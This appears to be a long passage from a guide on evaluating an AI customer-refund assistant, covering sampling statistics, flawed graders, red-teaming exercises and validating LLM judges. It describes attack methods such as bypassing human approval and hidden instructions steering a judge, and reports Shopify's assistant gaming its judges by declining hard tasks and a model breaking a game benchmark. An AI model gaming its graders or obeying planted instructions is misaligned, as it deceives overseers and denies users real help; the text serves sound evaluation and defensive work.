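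The shop therefore cannot be confident that the true rate is at least 90%. The lower end of the interval reaches 90% only if about 280 or more of the 300 conversations pass. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many conversations. This precision matters less in early development. With 30 cases, the margin of error can be as large as 18 points either way, but that is enough to notice a change that raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%.

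Repeated trials do not replace new cases. Running 30 cases ten times each gives 300 results but covers only 30 situations. If the assistant nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, the margin of error on a 90% pass rate is about 11 points, as it would be for 30 conversations.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons. On one leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which tests models on professional tasks, Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% with a margin of 4.7 points and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% with a margin of 4.9. If the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be 6.8 points, so Sonnet's two-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better model.

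A team can learn more by comparing two versions case by case on the same test set. Cases that both versions pass or both fail do not help show which is better. Suppose the new refund assistant passes 12 cases that the old one failed, and fails four that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 8% of the time. The new version is probably better, but the shop would benefit from running more cases, and it should read the four new failures regardless.

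### Sample sizes for rare failures

The standard error formula does not work for the shop's hard limit, because if the assistant pays no unverified customers in 300 trials, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the result were certain.

The shop can instead calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the assistant breaks the rule with probability p, the chance that it never breaks it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. An assistant that paid one unverified customer in every hundred would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

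Each of the 300 trials has to involve an unverified customer who is trying to get a refund, because the assistant cannot break this rule when the customer is verified. The result also applies only to customers like those in the test, so it is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle a fraudster who tries something new.

The same formula gives the earlier figures of 63% and 92,000 prompts for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 prompts is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or 37%, so the chance of seeing at least one is 63%. The chance of seeing none falls to 0.0001 at about 92,000 prompts.

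### Faulty tasks and graders

All these calculations assume that the grades are right. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less constrained scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from each change.

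In another case, the evaluation group METR found that several tasks in one of its benchmarks told models to reach a certain score but gave credit only for exceeding it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the target.

Faults like these are still common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks in the autumn, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. In a batch that Mantell and Stewart describe, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been released. Epoch may have chosen benchmarks it had doubts about, so the batch can't be used to estimate what share of all benchmarks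 are flawed. Epoch's own benchmarks can fail too, and Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break its board-game benchmark.

People are more likely to look for faults in a test when the score disappoints them. Anthropic had a reason to investigate a 42% for its own model, and a developer whose new version fails ten cases will read those ten transcripts closely. Wrongly accepted answers attract less attention. If a team corrects only the unfair failures, its pass rate will rise even when the product stays the same. The refund shop should therefore also read a random sample of the conversations that passed.

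### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen the tasks or their answers in training, so a good score may reflect memory. Epoch AI worried about this in its test on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old and that models know a lot about. The researchers, Mantell and Stewart, therefore repeated the test on the sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they reasonably conclude that prior knowledge was not the only source of the models' success.

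A private test set can become contaminated too. The developers of the refund assistant may paste a few test conversations into its instructions as examples, or adjust the wording until every known case passes. The assistant will then do better on those cases than on new ones. The usual remedy is to hide part of the set from the developers and run it only before a release. If the assistant passes 95% of the cases they work with and 85% of the hidden ones, the 85% is the better guide to what customers will experience.

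A benchmark is saturated when a product passes nearly every task it can pass, leaving no room to measure improvement. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all on Slay the Spire's base difficulty to winning over 90% of runs. The top model won only 20% at the hardest setting, so that setting can still be used to compare models when the base difficulty no longer can. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, rose from 40% to over 80% in a year, according to Anthropic. OpenAI has since found fundamental design and contamination problems in it. A saturated benchmark can also make a better model look disappointing. The code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 until it replaced its single-step coding tests with longer, more complex tasks, which showed the model's gains.

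Epoch AI removed one task from its set because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A product team in the same position would move the task to its regression suite and write a harder one for the capability suite.

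## Human red-teaming

Red-teamers look for failures that nobody thought to put in a test set. The practice began in military war games, where one team played the enemy, and computer-security specialists later adopted it for simulated break-ins.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 exercises that Microsoft's red team ran between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of the products tested were bare models, and the rest were apps, plugins and assistants built around a model.

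### Microsoft's lessons

The red team starts with the harm a product could do and works backwards to how someone could cause it. The risk depends on what the product can do and where people use it. The same model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and the most effective attacks usually combine weaknesses in several parts of the system. Some weaknesses have nothing to do with AI, so a test of the model alone would miss them. In one video-processing service, the team found an outdated software component that could give an attacker access to internal resources.

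Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarks, which measure harms that people have already defined. Red-teamers can discover new kinds of harm, for which other people can then write benchmarks. The team uses software to generate and repeat attacks, but relies on people to set priorities, judge specialist content and notice when a reply would upset someone. It does not expect ever to finish securing a system, so a realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

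This is a company's account of its own work. It has five case studies but no count of the failures the team found or later learned it had missed, so it is better evidence of how to run a red-teaming exercise than of how well red-teaming works.

Microsoft's first list of the ways agents fail, from April 2025, relied largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of exercises on live systems, which confirmed some of the predictions and contradicted others. Testers got around human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, partly because people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully. Testers also succeeded by spreading an attack over many steps, none of which looked wrong by itself. The refund shop should therefore test whole conversations, and its tests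 should include the staff who approve claims above $100.

### Planning an exercise for the refund assistant

The shop begins by identifying what could go wrong: a stranger could get a refund, a customer could see somebody else's address, or a customer who is owed a refund could fail to get it. Testers work in the same safe copy of the system that the shop uses for its test set. Before they start, the shop writes down what is off limits (such as the live shop and real customers' records), when to stop, and whom to call if a weakness also affects the live system.

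Red-teaming needs people with different knowledge. Two security specialists examine the software around the model, including the identity check and the connection to the order database. Three members of the refund team know how fraudsters behave and which exceptions staff normally allow. Each of the five makes ten attempts to get a refund without passing the identity check.

Ten ordinary customers look for the opposite failure, where the assistant refuses an honest claim. Each gets an honest claim that might look suspicious, such as a present with no order number or a parcel sent to an old address, and asks for the refund in their own words. Bullwinkel and colleagues also have testers play ordinary users, and think that harmful content is probably worse when such a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces the system to produce it.

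The briefing affects what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the harms named and the time allowed, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real briefings into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker. Its attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the briefing included examples and 14.4% when it did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

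The shop should not drop its definitions because of this result. The examples and definitions came with the original five briefings, so other differences between those briefings may explain the gaps. An AI attacker may also refuse to continue after reading a definition of harm, which a human tester is unlikely to do. But the experiment is a good reason to store the briefing alongside the results. The shop could also give some testers a specific target and let the others explore, since a narrow briefing can stop people from looking elsewhere.

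### Recording and judging what testers find

Testers save the full transcript and end state of each attempt, including the failed ones. For each finding, *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) recommends recording a title, the evidence, the risk type, the severity, a suggested fix and the exact conversation turns that establish the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues also record whom the tester was imitating, which weakness made the failure possible and what damage could follow.

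Someone else then repeats each finding from a clean start. Suppose an early version of the assistant produces these results, with 20 repeats of each:

| Finding | Repeats that failed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| $60 refund to a customer who had not passed the identity check | 4 of 20 | Blocks release, since it breaks the hard limit |
| Entitled customer refused after mentioning a family emergency | 10 of 20 | High, since honest customers will meet it without trying |
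| Curt reply to a customer who swore | 1 of 20 | Low |

The repeats show how often a failure recurs, but its severity also depends on how much damage it does, whether the shop can undo that damage, and who is likely to encounter the failure. The refund to a stranger ranks first even though it recurs less often than the wrongful refusal.

The payment records show whether a refund went to the wrong person, but other findings are harder to judge. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts. The interviewees were often unsure what counted as a success. An attack might work once and then fail, or a model might refuse at the start of a reply and comply by the end. They also found it hard to decide whether to count dangerous-sounding instructions that were too inaccurate to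 use.

Most of them still trusted human judgement more than an LLM judge's. One said that people "have a level of precision that models lack", and another complained that an automated judge gave the same prompt different scores. Yet only eight reported using human evaluation, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the graders, who included students, colleagues and online crowdworkers. Their trust seems to come from seeing the software make mistakes, because they had no agreed standard for measuring the human graders' accuracy.

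Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so product teams may be more systematic. But Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that even experts often gave different safety ratings to the same material, and disagreed most when users were suicidal or at risk of self-harm. The shop should have two people judge each unclear finding separately, record how often they disagree, and have a third person settle the disagreements.

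### Repair and retest

At Microsoft, the red team reports problems and the product team fixes them. This may take several rounds, because a fix can create a new weakness. For instance, if the developers tell the assistant to distrust emotional appeals, it may stop paying the fraudster but also refuse more customers who have had a real emergency.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes software that turns findings into regression tests. The tests can cover attacks and harmless requests, and developers can check a fix against variants of the original attack. For the emergency finding, the shop would write a matched pair of cases, as it did for the smashed kettle.

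The software can also run a test many times and require, for example, that the product behave safely in at least 80% of runs. That threshold might be acceptable for curt replies, but not for the identity rule. Even 20 repeats without a failure would be weak evidence of a repair, since by the rule of three the attack could still work up to about 15% of the time. A stronger repair is to make the payment software require a successful identity check before every refund. Testers would then focus on the check itself.

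### Why the success rate is not the failure rate

Suppose the five testers make 50 attempts in total, and ten end with a refund to an unverified customer. The success rate is 20%, but how often such refunds happen in ordinary use depends on how many people try to get one.

If one conversation in 1,000 involves a fraudster, and fraudsters succeed as often as the testers, the failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%. The shop would then make about two fraudulent refunds in 10,000 conversations. The red-team rate of 20% is 1,000 times higher for the same assistant. A random sample of 300 conversations would have about a 6% chance of containing any of these refunds.

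Real fraudsters may be less skilled than the testers, which would lower the number of wrongful refunds further. But the number could also rise quickly if somebody posts the method online. If 5% of conversations became attempts, the shop would make 100 wrongful refunds in 10,000 conversations and lose up to $10,000. The shop therefore treats the identity rule as a hard limit instead of relying on today's low rate.

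The opposite failure, refusing entitled customers, can be common in ordinary use and never appear in the fraud testers' results, because those five testers are pretending to be fraudsters. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations come from entitled customers, 4% of those customers mention an emergency, and the assistant refuses half of them. It would wrongly turn away 120 people.

Even within one exercise, the success rate depends on how the team counts. If four of the five testers got at least one refund, the team could truthfully report a rate of 20% per attempt or 80% per tester. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) reports a similar gap on a public platform where users try to break 30 AI systems. There, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

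Attack success rates can mislead when they are counted differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score was based on the most promising of 392 responses, the second on only one response. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. If the refund assistant's attack success rate falls from 20% to 10% between two rounds, the shop can credit the repairs only if the testers' skill, goals, time and method of counting stayed much the same.

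To estimate the failure rate in use, the shop needs a sample of ordinary conversations. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that error rates on a deliberately difficult test set are "not representative of average production traffic". To estimate how often a model will fail, its researchers have tried replaying real conversations and letting an unreleased model write the next reply, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes. They can check the estimate against real use after release.

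### When the red team finds nothing

A clean result means that these testers, with this briefing and this much time, did not break this version of the product. The shop cannot use the rule of three to conclude from 50 failed attacks that the product's failure rate is below 6%, because the attacks were not a random sample. Each tester also learns from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent.

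Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of finding a certain weakness. If they work separately, five testers have a 59% chance of all missing it, and 20 testers have a 12% chance. But if the weakness appears only in Spanish and nobody on the team speaks Spanish, 20 testers will miss it just as five would. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue that when testers find few harms, the result reflects their instructions as well as the model.

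Finding no problems is more reassuring when the testers are skilled, varied and well informed about the system. The shop could check their ability by planting a known weakness in one copy of the assistant. If nobody finds it, their failure to find problems in the real version is only weak evidence that it has none.

### Human and automated red-teaming

Mulla and colleagues' data also cover manual and automated attacks on the same 30 targets, with 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. Successful manual attacks were faster, however, with a median time of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

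The researchers did not assign users to a method at random, so people who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or determined. The speed comparison is also skewed, because users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve in a minute, and the researchers initially labelled every session with ten or fewer requests as manual. Dreadnode, which published the study and runs the platform, is a vendor in this field. The data support automation as a way to try more variations, but they do not show that software can replace people, because people chose the targets and wrote the scripts.

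Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated repetition. Their figures offer only limited support, since users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of challenges and those who only automated solved 76.9%. Some of the mixed group may have turned to automation because they had already failed to solve a challenge by hand. More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cautions against directly comparing human and automated success rates, because human skill varies widely and an automated attempt costs far less.

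Some evidence on novelty and cost comes from ordinary computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested both on the same computer network. The AI agent found a weakness in an old server that every human missed. It also reported a minor fault in another system and moved on, missing a much more serious one, whereas the best humans tended to dig deeper after a first success. One version of the agent cost $18.21 an hour, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on the paper's salary figure of $125,034 a year.

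People still have to review the findings from automated attacks. The system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) ran 674 attacks on one of Meta's models in about three hours and classified 232 findings as critical. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 58 hours to confirm them.

Human testers also know the context. The shop's refund staff know that someone returning a gift often has no order number, while an automated tester will use that fact only if it appears in its instructions or data. The shop could have its staff and security specialists find the first examples of each weakness, then use software to try hundreds of variations.

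### Criticisms of red-teaming

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater", which looks protective but offers little protection. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable as one method among several. The criticism applies to a company that announces a red-team exercise without publishing its scope, staffing or results.

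Red-teaming coverage is often uneven. Nineteen of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study tested only single messages and replies, even though some attacks work only over a longer conversation. They also rarely considered which users a failure would harm. A team can reduce these gaps by listing its risks and user groups beforehand and recording which ones nobody tested. Some gaps will remain, but red-teaming is still useful because finding one serious failure is enough to justify a repair.

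The results also depend on who takes part. None of the people interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Some companies now recruit mental-health professionals, but Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, point out that most people turn to other kinds of community support in a crisis, and worked with faith leaders instead. For the refund shop, customers who are elderly, write in a second language or rarely shop online would be more useful testers than clergy. Choosing testers who resemble the product's users reduces the problem, although a small group will never represent everyone.

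Another team, or the same team a month later, may find different failures. This makes red-teaming a poor way to compare products, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that many exercises are meant as a kind of "existence proof" that a failure is possible, not as measurements. Even if an exercise is hard to repeat, the company can reproduce each finding and add it to the regression suite.

The work can also harm testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) cites research linking it to poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Testers may have to imitate abusive people for hours and read the model's responses. Microsoft's team recommends letting testers withdraw when they need to and giving them mental-health support. Automation can reduce the role-playing, but someone still has to check the results. For the 2026 experiment on briefings,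 Feffer and colleagues used an AI attacker and an AI judge, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when reviewing the output. Testers of a refund assistant will probably be exposed to less of this, but the shop should still warn them before asking them to test how the assistant handles threats and abuse, and let them decline.

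## Using a language model as a judge

A week of red-teaming or one run of the test set can produce hundreds of conversations for the refund shop to grade. Code checks the payments, and an LLM judge assesses whether the assistant's messages were accurate, clear and civil.

### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose the assistant verifies the customer whose kettle was smashed, issues the $40 refund and writes that the money will arrive within three days. The shop's software then puts together a prompt for the judge that contains the rubric (the written grading rules), the refund policy, the transcript and the refund record.

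Following the rubric, the judge checks whether the policy or the record supports everything the assistant said about the refund. The record confirms the $40, but neither document mentions three days. The judge writes one sentence quoting the three-day promise, followed by the word "FAIL". Ordinary code reads that word and stores it with the trial. Developers can read the sentence later to see why the conversation failed, or whether the judge made a mistake.

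Some teams calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, instead of from the text it writes. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability. If a judge gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. This captures how close the decision was, but many providers do not reveal these probabilities.

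A judge may also grade the same conversation differently on two runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The shop should use the least random setting available and grade some conversations several times to see how much the verdicts vary.

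### Pass/fail, scales, pairs and reference answers

A pass/fail verdict suits the shop because its criterion is a pass rate. It also forces the people writing the rubric to decide what separates a pass from a fail.

A scale, such as 1 to 5, records more detail, but someone still has to decide which score is good enough. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question. The weakest model finished near the bottom of most rankings but still averaged 16.4 points out of 25. A team with a 60% threshold would have accepted every model in the study.

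Judges also use scales differently. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. A 4 from one judge may therefore mean something different from a 4 from another, and a team that changes its judge cannot compare new scores with old ones.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs. This can reveal small differences between two versions of the assistant that would get the same score on a coarse scale. But both explanations may be bad, so pairwise wins cannot show that the assistant meets the 90% criterion.

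The judge can also compare an output with an approved reference answer. This works well for facts, such as the amount paid in a refund, which the judge can check against the refund record. But there are many clear ways to explain a refusal, and the judge may fail a good explanation because it differs from the reference.

### Writing the rubric

Anthropic recommends a structured rubric and a separate judge for each quality, instead of one judge for everything. It gives no measurements to support this, but the reasoning is plausible, since a polite tone could make a single judge more lenient about a false promise. People have a similar tendency. In the data Narayanan used, crowdworkers' scores for four qualities had an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.44 for experts, which suggests that overall impressions influenced the crowdworkers' scores more. However, three judges cost roughly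 three times as much as one.

Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it does not make something up. Someone on the shop's staff should then grade the conversations marked "Unknown". If the shop left them out and they were worse than average, its pass rate would be too high.

The refund shop could use three judges, each with one row of this rubric:

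| Quality | Fail if the assistant... | Do not fail it for... | Answer "Unknown" if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | makes a claim about the refund that the policy or refund record contradicts or does not support | paraphrasing the policy correctly | the record or the relevant part of the policy is missing |
| Clarity | leaves out the decision, the reason for it or what the customer should do next | short replies or small spelling mistakes | the transcript breaks off before the decision |
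| Civility | insults, mocks or blames the customer | refusing a claim firmly | part of the assistant's reply is missing |

All three judges also get the same closing instructions, which tell them to quote the words they based the verdict on, end with "PASS", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN", and ignore any instructions inside the transcript. Without that last instruction, a customer could write that the conversation deserves a pass, and the judge might obey.

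The criteria need to be concrete because judges asked a question like "Was the reply good?" must each choose their own standard. This rubric still has gaps. The red-teamers found that the assistant once replied curtly to a customer who swore, and the civility row does not make clear whether that is a failure. The refund staff should decide, then add the case to the rubric as an example.

### Judges that gather evidence

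An ordinary judge receives only what the shop puts in its prompt. If the assistant writes that a returned parcel reached the warehouse on Tuesday, and the judge's prompt contains no tracking data, the judge cannot verify the claim.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that look for missing evidence before deciding. Such a judge chooses a check, carries it out, adds the result to its notes and decides whether to check anything else. It might query a database, search the web or run code. Some systems split the checks between several models, keep a memory of earlier findings or write a plan first. Asking several models for an overall score and counting the votes is not this kind of judging, because the models gather no new evidence.

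Gathering evidence does not always make a judge's verdicts more accurate. You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence with three models that reason at length but do no such checking. On RM-Bench, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 83.7% and the best of the other models scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 66.7%, slightly below the 67.7% of the best other model, and the remaining four evidence-gathering judges scored between 45% and 52%. Both benchmarks mostly ask a judge to choose between two finished answers, so they are a weak test of whether looking things up helps. The judges compared were also small models.

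A judge that gathers its own evidence costs more and takes longer, and it can search in the wrong place or misread what it finds. Access to outside systems also creates security risks, since a hidden instruction in a document could lead the judge to misuse its tools. Every verdict on accuracy depends on the refund record, so ordinary code can attach that record to each transcript. A judge with tools makes more sense for claims about parcels, discounts and earlier calls, where the evidence differs from case to case. That judge should work on a read-only copy of the data.

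### Checking the judge against people

Even a judge with a narrow task needs checking. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a flight-booking assistant followed 20 company rules. Code could check 16 of them. An LLM judge helped check the other four, which depended on meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. After a study with human labels, the researchers re-scored all their results using code alone.

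To validate its judges, the refund shop needs people to grade a sample of conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts. Suppose refund staff grade the messages in 200 conversations, including extra difficult ones so that there are enough failures to study. The messages pass only if they are accurate, clear and civil, so the shop combines its three judges' verdicts in the same way:

| | Staff pass | Staff fail | Total |
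|---|---|---|---|
| Judges pass | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| Judges fail | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judges and staff agree on 180 conversations, or 90%. But a judge that passed everything would agree with the staff 80% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

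The staff pass 80% of conversations and the judges pass 82%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% of conversations and both would fail 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 69.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which the judge that passes everything scores, means no more agreement than chance.

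Kappa also depends on the mix of conversations. If the sample had 180 good conversations and 20 bad ones, and the judges made errors at the same rates, agreement would rise to 92.5% but kappa would fall to 0.61. The shop should therefore report the whole table. The table also shows the direction of the errors, which the shop needs when it corrects the overall pass rate for the judges' mistakes.

A judge's verdicts can be highly consistent and still almost useless. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated the same responses into five languages and checked whether a judge's verdicts stayed the same. The judge Command-A was 98.7% consistent on the safety of responses in areas such as financial advice, but it scored only 0.09 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa because it gave nearly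 every response the same verdict.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, a judge with 85% raw agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48. The researchers' explanation, chance agreement, can account for only part of this gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common. The raw figure also left out every pair that people had called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest.

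A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. Norman and colleagues advise testing a judge on at least two benchmarks of different kinds. The shop's own 200 graded conversations are more informative for its purposes than either benchmark.

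### Shopify's Sidekick

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, describes this kind of validation in an article based on a 2025 conference talk. Its assistant, Sidekick, helps merchants with tasks such as finding all their customers in Toronto or writing product descriptions. Shopify used to test Sidekick on carefully chosen examples but switched to samples of real merchant conversations because these better reflected what merchants asked for.

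At least three product experts label each conversation on several criteria. Shopify measures how well the experts agree with one another and treats that as the most it can expect from an LLM judge. At first, the judges' agreement with the experts was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.02. After repeated changes to the judges' instructions, it rose to 0.61, compared with 0.69 among the experts.

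As another check, Shopify then randomly replaces the judge with a person in the group of graders for each conversation. If it is hard to tell which groups include the judge, Shopify considers the judge trustworthy.

Once Shopify had judges it could trust, it built a simulated merchant to compare new versions of Sidekick. The merchant is a language model that takes the goals from real conversations and pursues them with each candidate version. The judges grade the results, so Shopify can pick the best version before any real merchant uses it.

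The rise from 0.02 to 0.61 shows how much the wording of a judge's instructions can matter. But Shopify does not report how many conversations it used or whether it measured the final figure on new ones. If it measured 0.61 on the same conversations it used to adjust the instructions, the figure may be too high. The refund shop should set aside some graded conversations for a final check, as it does with its test cases.

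Shopify later used the judges' scores to train Sidekick's model, which learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring, sometimes by explaining why it could not help instead of attempting a difficult task. Shopify had to update the judges and its code-based checks. The refund shop could face a milder version of this problem if its developers keep rewriting the assistant's instructions until its answers pass the judges' checks.

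### Whose verdicts the judge should match

Shopify's figures show that its judges grade much as its product experts do. Merchants might have graded the same conversations differently.

Narayanan's study shows how much this choice can matter. It used a public set of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one judge score all the summaries, then calculated the Pearson correlation between its scores and each group's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

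Across the four qualities, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A better judge would probably not have closed the gap, because the experts' own ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. When Narayanan compared models across a 64-fold range of sizes, average correlation with the experts rose with size from 0.13 to 0.55 but stayed near zero with the crowdworkers.

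Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, so they are a poor guide to which system is best. A team that checked only agreement among its graders would have missed this problem.

The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right. Still, the result is a good reason to report whose grades a judge matched instead of just saying "humans".

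The refund shop should choose graders for each quality separately. Refund staff are the best people to check accuracy because they know the policy. The shop should ask customers to judge clarity, since staff who know the policy may understand an explanation that would confuse a customer.

### Position, length and a judge's own style

Judges that compare two answers may favour one because of its position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, gave each pair of answers to four families of judges in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Picking winners at random would change the winner half the time, so the order was influencing the verdicts.

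Those were older models that anyone can download, and newer judges vary widely. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro split its choices almost evenly between the two positions, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent but biased. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes. The shop's pass/fail judges avoid this problem because they see one conversation at a time.

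Studies disagree on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they used a single prompt and switched off the judges' built-in reasoning. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer medical answers can be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. The refund shop can test its own judges by adding harmless filler to some replies and checking whether the verdicts change.

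Judges also tend to favour text from their own model. Ansari and colleagues measured this by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model does not look more biased because it writes better answers. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Perhaps an eighth of the measured bias arises because each outside judge also moves its own answer up, which pushes the others down.

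The judges did not know who had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the bias only slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The bias therefore seems to come from the text itself, perhaps from a familiar style. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the bias led a judge to prefer a worse answer. Epoch AI did find that models preferred their own output to better human work.

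The preference extends to related models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, no judge graded its own output, but judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but some weaker Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down.

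If the refund shop is choosing between a Claude model and a GPT model for its assistant, it should therefore avoid using either as the only judge. A judge from a third company or a panel from several companies is safer, though neither removes the errors that different models share.

### Grading harmful and adversarial outputs

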